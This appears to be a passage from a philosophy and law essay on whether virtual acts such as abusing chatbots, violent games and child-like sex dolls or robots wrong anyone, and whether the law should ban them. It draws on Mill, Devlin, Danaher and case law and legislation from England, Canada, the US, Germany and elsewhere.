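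The company's main reason was victim-based. The feature would do little to protect the user's character, since he can open a new conversation at once. It would do more for the model, if the model can be distressed.

A chatbot's words are poor evidence that it can be harmed. A dog doesn't learn to yelp from descriptions of pain, but a chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of distress, and might well plead for mercy whether or not it felt anything. Nobody knows how to reliably estimate the probability that a chatbot is sentient from this evidence. We also can't take every bare possibility of sentience seriously, because then we would have to worry about thermostats.

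We don't need to know the precise odds that a chatbot can be hurt to decide about a man who torments one for fun. Very little would be lost if he stopped, so even a small chance that he is hurting something is a good reason to stop. That same chance would be a much weaker reason to give up a chatbot that helps doctors with their notes, or to keep an old model running forever at great expense. How much caution is reasonable depends on what we would give up as well as on the odds of harm.

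Uncertainty also changes what he may be guilty of. If the chatbot feels nothing, he is like Frick's Lara, who drove home drunk and hit nobody. If it does suffer, he is like Ursula, who ran over a child, and the chatbot has a complaint against him. He may be equally at fault either way, but he has wronged someone only if the chatbot suffers. If he has heard that it might suffer and doesn't care, his indifference is a further fault. The player in case D need not have that fault, since the player knows that the bystander is only an image.

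Sparrow's asymmetry also weakens if there is a reasonable chance that a chatbot can be hurt, because someone who refrains from abusing it for that reason may be showing real kindness. Somebody who leaves out water for hedgehogs, without knowing whether any visit her garden, is being kind even if none comes. But she knows what hedgehogs need, while the chatbot's user would have to guess what is good or bad for it, and the polite words that please a person might make no difference to it.

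## Whether the law should forbid acts that harm only the perpetrator's character

Suppose Derek's colleague finds out how he spends his evenings and asks the police to stop him. An officer could agree that Derek is doing something wrong and still say that it isn't a police matter. A man who never answers his dying father's letters may cause far more pain than Derek does, but no court will punish him. Anyone who wants the law to forbid a purely virtual act therefore has to show that it is the kind of wrong the state should prohibit.

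### Mill and the legal moralists

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the state may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Under this harm principle, if Derek's game worsens only his own character, his friends may argue with him or avoid him, but a court may not fine him.

The causal version of the corruption argument can satisfy the harm principle, since a game that made its players dangerous would harm other people. But Mill preferred to restrict individuals who had shown they were dangerous. He thought the law should generally leave drunkenness alone, but could forbid a man from getting drunk if he had already been violent while drunk.

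Legal moralism is the view that the law may forbid conduct because it is immoral, even if it harms nobody else. The English judge Patrick Devlin defended it in 1959, after a government committee had recommended legalising sex in private between consenting men. Devlin argued that a society needs a shared morality as well as a government to hold it together, so it may defend itself against vice as it does against treason. He would have asked an ordinary reasonable man what that morality was, and he took strong disgust as a sign that toleration had reached its limit. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that private sexual acts threatened society. Parliament adopted the committee's recommendation for England and Wales in 1967.

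Few people now defend the ban that Devlin's test supported, and this counts heavily against the test. It counts less against legal moralists who think the law should follow sound moral reasoning rather than popular feeling, but legislators who share the popular feeling will usually believe their reasoning is sound.

Joel Feinberg, who devised the example of the hiker and the cabin, accepted offence as a second ground for criminal law. But he thought lawmakers had to weigh how intense the offence was, and how easily people could avoid it, against the value of the conduct. Passengers on a crowded bus can't escape a man who does something disgusting in the next seat. If he does it at home with the curtains drawn, he offends only people who think about it, and Feinberg was very reluctant to let the law protect them from that. Offence is therefore a weak ground for banning anything Derek does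 alone.

In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, Danaher draws on two more recent versions of legal moralism. The philosopher Antony Duff thinks that criminal law should deal with "public wrongs", meaning immoral conduct that calls for a collective response and deserves public condemnation. A man who beats his wife where nobody can see still commits a public wrong, because the rest of us share the responsibility of calling him to account for what he did to her. It is harder to say on whose behalf we would call Derek to account. Duff thinks his theory can cover extreme pornography and hate speech, but hate speech at least is about real people who might feel threatened.

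Steven Wall's theory is closer to the corruption argument. It has four steps.

1. The law may protect a person's well-being.
2. Nobody lives well without self-respect, meaning a belief that one's life and projects are worthwhile.
3. Self-respect depends on good moral habits.
4. So the law may protect a person's moral character.

The third step is doubtful, because a contented bully may firmly believe that his projects are worthwhile. Wall could say that the bully lacks the right kind of self-respect. But if the right kind of self-respect already includes being good, the argument gives people who doubt that bad people live badly no reason to accept its conclusion.

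A ban may also fail to improve character. Someone who gives up a cruel game only because he fears a fine has not become kinder, since on Aristotle's account virtue involves acting for the right reasons. Wall answers the related worry that such laws take away people's freedom to shape their own moral lives. He says the law can make an option harder without removing it, and that a ban may give more freedom to someone with a compulsion. The second point is true of a gambler who asks casinos to turn him away, but Derek hasn't asked anyone to stop him.

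### Danaher's two premises

Danaher applies these theories to robots that look like children or that imitate refusing sex. He assumes that the robots are not sentient and, initially, that using them affects nobody else.

1. The criminal law may properly deal with wrongful conduct even if it harms nobody else.
2. Simulating rape or child abuse with such a robot is wrongful conduct of the relevant kind.
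3. So the criminal law may properly deal with it.

The conclusion is modest, because other considerations could still outweigh the reasons for a ban. Danaher doesn't defend the first premise. He says that people who accept Wall's or Duff's theory should accept it, and he has a good deal of sympathy with Mill's side. In a blog post, *Should we criminalise robotic rape and robotic child sexual abuse?*, he told a reader that the argument might work as a reductio of legal moralism, with its conclusion showing that the theories go too far. He added that this wouldn't bother him much.

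He begins his defence of the second premise with people who are mistaken about what they are doing. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld a man's conviction for an attempted drugs offence although the powder he was carrying was harmless vegetable matter. English law would likewise find the man in case C guilty of attempted murder, although he stabbed a dummy. Someone who mistook a robot for a real child would also be guilty of an attempt.

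Hardly anyone will make that mistake, so Danaher turns to users who know what the robot is. Following Patridge, he argues that such a user either wants the real thing or is insensitive to what the act means in a society where real abuse is common. He thinks this inference is safer with robots than with video games, because the user acts with his own body and not through a game character. He also cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a lifelike doll's head against a table, although they knew it was a doll. Someone who enjoys abusing a robot must either lack this resistance or have worked to overcome it.

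Whether overcoming it is a fault depends on why he overcame it, since the medical student at her fiftieth operation has overcome it without fault. One reader of the blog post suggested an innocent reason, that some people might be attracted to robots precisely because they aren't human. Danaher replied that such a person wouldn't need the robot to look like a child or to imitate refusal. That is a good reply, so the second premise is quite plausible as a claim about what most users of these robots would be like.

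Another reader pointed out that consenting adults may legally act out the same fantasies with each other, and asked why the law should treat a person alone with a machine more harshly. If the law punishes that person for taking a vicious pleasure, the couple might take the same pleasure. The obvious defense of the couple is that they wrong nobody, but neither does the person with the machine.

A deeper difficulty is that the two premises don't fit together well, because Wall would let the law protect character from damage, whereas Danaher's evidence mostly concerns what the user is already like. If a man buys a robot because of a desire he has had since he was fifteen, the purchase may reveal a bad character without making it worse. Danaher's evidence doesn't settle whether using the robot makes him worse. Duff's theory avoids this problem because it doesn't require damage to character, but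 Duff still has to explain what the man owes the public when he is alone.

### When nobody knows the effects

Danaher then drops the assumption that the robots affect nobody else. If they make real abuse more likely, the case for a ban is stronger, and even Mill could accept it. If they make real abuse less likely, the case for a ban fails. If the evidence is ambiguous, which he expects, he thinks the case survives and may even be slightly stronger.

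Danaher bases this last claim on the legal philosopher Leslie Green's view that the law should help to improve a society's sexual morality. Many men still don't take refusals seriously enough, and women restrict their lives because of it. Danaher argues that we shouldn't risk making this worse by permitting robots designed to refuse sex so that users can ignore the refusal. He suggests that the law might also require sex robots to give a clear signal of consent before anyone can use them.

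Uncertainty about the robots' effects doesn't by itself favour a ban. As with violent games, a small effect could be harmful or beneficial, and if the robots are as likely to prevent offences as to cause them, the uncertainty favours neither side. Danaher can say that the moral objection is enough to favour a ban in that case, but his argument then depends on the first premise. Green's argument doesn't remove the uncertainty either, since whether banning the robots would teach men to respect refusals is an empirical question.

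### How courts have used character, harm and offence

English obscenity law explicitly uses the corruption argument. The test in *R v Hicklin* (1868) was whether material tended "to deprave and corrupt" people open to such influences. Parliament kept those words in the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which, as Chatterjee notes in *Child sex dolls and robots*, applies the test to people likely to read, see or hear the material. When booksellers argued in *DPP v Whyte* (1972) that their regular customers were already corrupt, the House of Lords answered that the Act also protects people from further corruption. An effect on customers' minds was enough, even if they never acted on it.

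Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, material is obscene if it tends to corrupt its likely readers, not merely because it offends them. In 1968 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of the publishers of the novel *Last Exit to Brooklyn*, partly because the judge hadn't properly explained to the jury their defence that the book was so horrifying it would put readers off the conduct it described. The Act punishes people who publish obscene material, or keep it to publish for profit, but a reader who corrupts himself at home commits no offence under it. So even this law is concerned with what one person does to another's character.

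In *R v Butler* (1992), a case about a Winnipeg shop that sold and rented pornographic videos, Canada's Supreme Court rejected the enforcement of conventional sexual morality as a purpose of obscenity law. It held instead that material was obscene if it created a serious enough risk of harm, meaning that it predisposed people to antisocial acts, such as men mistreating women. The judges admitted that a direct link would be hard to prove, but thought it reasonable for Parliament to presume that such material changes attitudes. This is the causal version of the corruption argument, in which viewers' characters matter only because of what the viewers may do, and the court set a low standard of proof for it.

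In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech makes it much harder to rely on a similar presumption. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone just for possessing obscene films at home, because the government has no business controlling private thoughts. The court later allowed states to ban child pornography because making it harms real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children. The government had argued that such images whet the appetites of abusers. The court answered that a tendency to encourage crime wasn't enough to justify the ban, and that the government may not make laws to control thought.

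In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California relied on research by psychologists such as Anderson, but the majority found that the research didn't prove that games cause aggression. It noted that the effects were small and no different from those of other media, including cartoons. The majority also said that disgust isn't a valid reason to restrict expression.

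| Law or case | What carried the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene Publications Act 1959 | The character of likely readers | Publishers commit an offence |
| *R v Butler* (1992) | Harm to others through changed attitudes | Ban upheld |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | No sufficient harm; control of thought rejected | Ban struck down |
| *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) | Harm not proved; disgust rejected | Ban struck down |

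The American decisions apply a constitution that protects expression unusually strongly, so they don't show that the character of players is unimportant. A philosopher could agree with both decisions and still think that Simon's enjoyment is vicious.

### Computer-made images and child-like dolls

British law on images of child abuse doesn't require a real child. Since 1994 it has covered computer-made images that look like photographs, and a 2009 Act made it an offence to possess certain drawings and cartoons, with a maximum sentence of three years. Chatterjee reports that Parliament accepted that making such drawings doesn't directly harm a child, but banned possessing them because of the effects they might have: offenders could use them to groom children, and they might reinforce inappropriate desires.

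The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which received Royal Assent on 29 April, adds an offence of making, possessing or supplying a computer program adapted to produce such images. The offence has a maximum sentence of five years and did not come into force immediately. The government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that offenders often use these programs to make images of real children. Investigators found one web page linking to programs that could imitate 128 named victims. The factsheet also says that the images make real victims harder to identify and normalise abuse. Of these reasons, only the normalising of abuse would clearly apply to an invented child whom nobody could mistake for a real one. The Act has defences for the communications regulator and the intelligence agencies, so it allows for people like Luck's official,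 who has to look at such material for his job.

*Five-year sentences* (Rivera, 2026) reports that the government also moved in April to criminalise possessing or publishing pornography in which adults pretend to be children. The performers may be consenting adults, with no child involved, so this comes closer to legal moralism than the rules on computer-made images do. Even so, the government called the material harmful and didn't say that it made viewers worse people.

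Dolls have been harder for British law to deal with. Chatterjee argues that a solid object is neither a photograph nor an image, so prosecutors have relied on an 1876 customs law against importing indecent articles. In 2017 a court gave one man two years in prison for importing a doll and eight months for his abuse images. Border officials intercepted 123 dolls in just over a year. Prosecutors charged seven people with importing them, six of whom also faced allegations about child pornography.

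Those figures fit the revealing version of the corruption argument, and prosecutors have described dolls as a possible sign of other offending. But the seven may not be typical of the buyers, and evidence of a crime is ordinarily a reason to investigate that crime. A reviewer of a later paper by Danaher objected that if every burglar had a tattoo, we still shouldn't ban tattoos. Danaher agreed but replied that dolls differ because people have some reason to suspect a causal link. That reply makes the argument depend on the causal version.

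In September 2026 the British government backed a bill that would make it an offence to make, sell or own a child-like sexual abuse doll, with up to five years in prison. Its announcement, *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls* (2026), says the bill would help the police stop abusers before they harm real children. It also quotes the NSPCC, a children's charity, as saying that there is no comprehensive evidence that dolls prevent offences, and that using them could desensitise adults. The bill was still before the House of Commons in early November, according to UK Parliament's page on the *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026). The charity's point resembles Danaher's about ambiguous evidence, since it would require defenders of the dolls to prove that they do good.

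Australia treats child sex dolls as child exploitation material, with maximum sentences of ten years for importing one and fifteen for possessing one, according to *Safeguarding*, by the British training company SSS Learning. Kentucky banned the dolls in 2024. Ladd (2026) reports in *Court upholds Kentucky's ban on child sex dolls after constitutional challenge* that a county judge rejected a challenge to the ban in October 2026.

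Germany banned child sex dolls in 2021. According to Rath (2026), in *Verbot von Kindersexpuppen*, parliament passed the ban within a year of a television report about the dolls, and nobody protested in public because the targets were paedophiles. The official reasoning was that using a doll could awaken or strengthen a wish to do the same to a child. Two men complained to Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, that the ban violated their right to sexual self-determination. The court announced in *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints challenging criminal law provisions* (2026) that it had rejected both complaints. Judge Offenloch dissented, calling the ban moral legislation without a sufficiently rational basis and an impermissible intrusion into the core of private life. Rath considers the evidence anything but clear and describes the supposed danger as conjecture.

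American law on computer-generated images is still unsettled. After *Ashcroft*, Congress passed a narrower law in 2003 against obscene images of child abuse, including drawings. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge against a man for possessing obscene computer-generated images at home, but let charges for making and sending them go ahead. The government appealed.

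### Removal without legislation

In 2025, online stores removed many games about sexual violence, although no new law required it. In April, after a campaign by the Australian group Collective Shout and others, the developer of a game that rewarded players for rape withdrew it from Steam, the largest online store for computer games. In July the group published an open letter asking card companies and payment firms to stop handling payments for stores that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. Steam's owner, Valve, then banned content that broke the standards of its payment firms, card networks and banks, and removed hundreds of games. Another store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from its search pages while it reviewed them.

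Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or demanded restrictions. Valve replied that payment intermediaries had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage the company's reputation. The rule mentions images that are patently offensive and lack serious artistic value. Campaigners argued that the games encouraged violence against women, but the rule concerned offence and reputation.

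A shopkeeper may refuse to stock a book because he thinks it's vile, and removing a game punishes no player. But a few payment firms handle most card purchases, so a game they won't accept is hard to sell anywhere, and its developer has no court to appeal to. California had to defend its evidence in *Brown*, whereas the payment firms didn't have to produce any. The sweep at itch.io also went well beyond the complaint, hiding adult games that had nothing to do with rape.

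### Privacy, thought and mistakes

People use dolls and play games at home, so enforcing a ban on them means searching homes or monitoring what people do there. Danaher replies that many devices are already connected to the internet and that people may care less about privacy than they once did. He also says the police could concentrate on makers and sellers. Only the last reply is good, because the ease of watching people doesn't justify watching them. But it doesn't answer the privacy objection to the German law or the British bill, which apply to owners too.

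Chatterjee proposes a narrower law. She would ban any doll or robot modelled on a real child, and restrict other dolls that people circulate or intend to circulate. She would exempt an invented figure that someone makes for his own private use. Canada's Supreme Court made a similar exception in *R v Sharpe* (2001). It upheld a ban on possessing child pornography but exempted written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps entirely to himself.

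Taking away a man's child sex doll doesn't control his thoughts, since he can still imagine whatever he likes. But if the law takes it because his pleasure is vicious, the same reason applies to a private drawing, a diary or a daydream. A legal moralist can say that punishing daydreams would do too much harm, but would have to admit that daydreaming deserves punishment as much as owning the doll does. A law based on danger to children avoids this problem because its rationale covers only what endangers them.

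Lawmakers may also be mistaken about what is vicious, as Devlin's contemporaries were, or about who has the vice. The 2009 Act reduces the second risk because it applies regardless of what the owner enjoyed. One of its conditions is that an image must seem to exist mainly for sexual arousal. That works tolerably well for objects with one likely use, but it wouldn't work for ordinary violent games. Colin, Ruth and Derek all bought the same game, and the police can't tell from the purchase which of them is imagining a colleague's death.

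### Whether a ban could make things worse

In 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that child-like robots might help treat paedophiles as methadone helps treat heroin addicts. If so, a ban could leave some people more likely to abuse a real child. Danaher accepts that good evidence of this would outweigh the moral objection to the robots.

Danaher has changed his views on how to deal with the uncertainty. In *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, Danaher (2017) argued that any troubling symbolism of sex robots in general could be removed or reformed. Since nobody could predict the robots' effects, he proposed treating them as a social experiment under ethical rules like those for medical trials. In *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, Danaher (2019) says he is partly arguing against himself and gives four reasons for doubting that an experiment with child-like robots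 would succeed.

Arkin's idea departs from the usual therapy, which helps paedophiles control their desires and doesn't offer them an outlet. The evidence that people can get rid of an urge by indulging it is also poor, as Bushman's punchbag experiment suggests. Studies in psychology and medicine often exaggerate their findings, and a randomised trial would be very difficult because most paedophiles are unknown to researchers. Danaher notes that forty years of research on pornography have produced no clear answer about its effects.

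Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri are more hopeful. They cite figures suggesting that child abuse didn't rise when abuse images became easier to get, and they argue that a paedophile who uses a substitute to avoid harming children shows concern for them. Danaher replies that the figures are indirect evidence, since many other things changed over the same period. He also cites research in which about 30 per cent of people convicted of possessing child pornography had abused children too, though that percentage doesn't establish whether the images led to the abuse. A research survey that Danaher cites found no evidence either way about the effects of sex robots.

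He concludes that child-like robots should be restricted, but he doesn't think this requires prison. He suggests a general ban with heavy fines, entry on a register of sex offenders, or a prohibition on running a company. Entry on a register can lose a man his job and home, so it can be a severe penalty too. He also accepts that someone could reasonably prefer a strictly licensed trial, with results published whether or not they supported the treatment.

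Danaher's doubts about whether research would work are good reasons not to spend public money on a trial, but much weaker reasons to punish someone who has harmed nobody. Banning the sale of the dolls and letting the police seize them is easier to justify, because an owner loses little by giving up a doll and the harm to a child, if there is any, would be terrible. The same reasoning supported leaving a chatbot alone when it might be able to suffer. Five years in prison is a much greater loss to the owner, and nobody has strong enough evidence to justify it.

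The law can also act on evidence about particular people. English courts can make a sexual harm prevention order, which forbids a convicted offender to do certain things when that is necessary to protect the public. A court could use one to forbid him to own a doll, much as Mill would have restricted the violent drunk.
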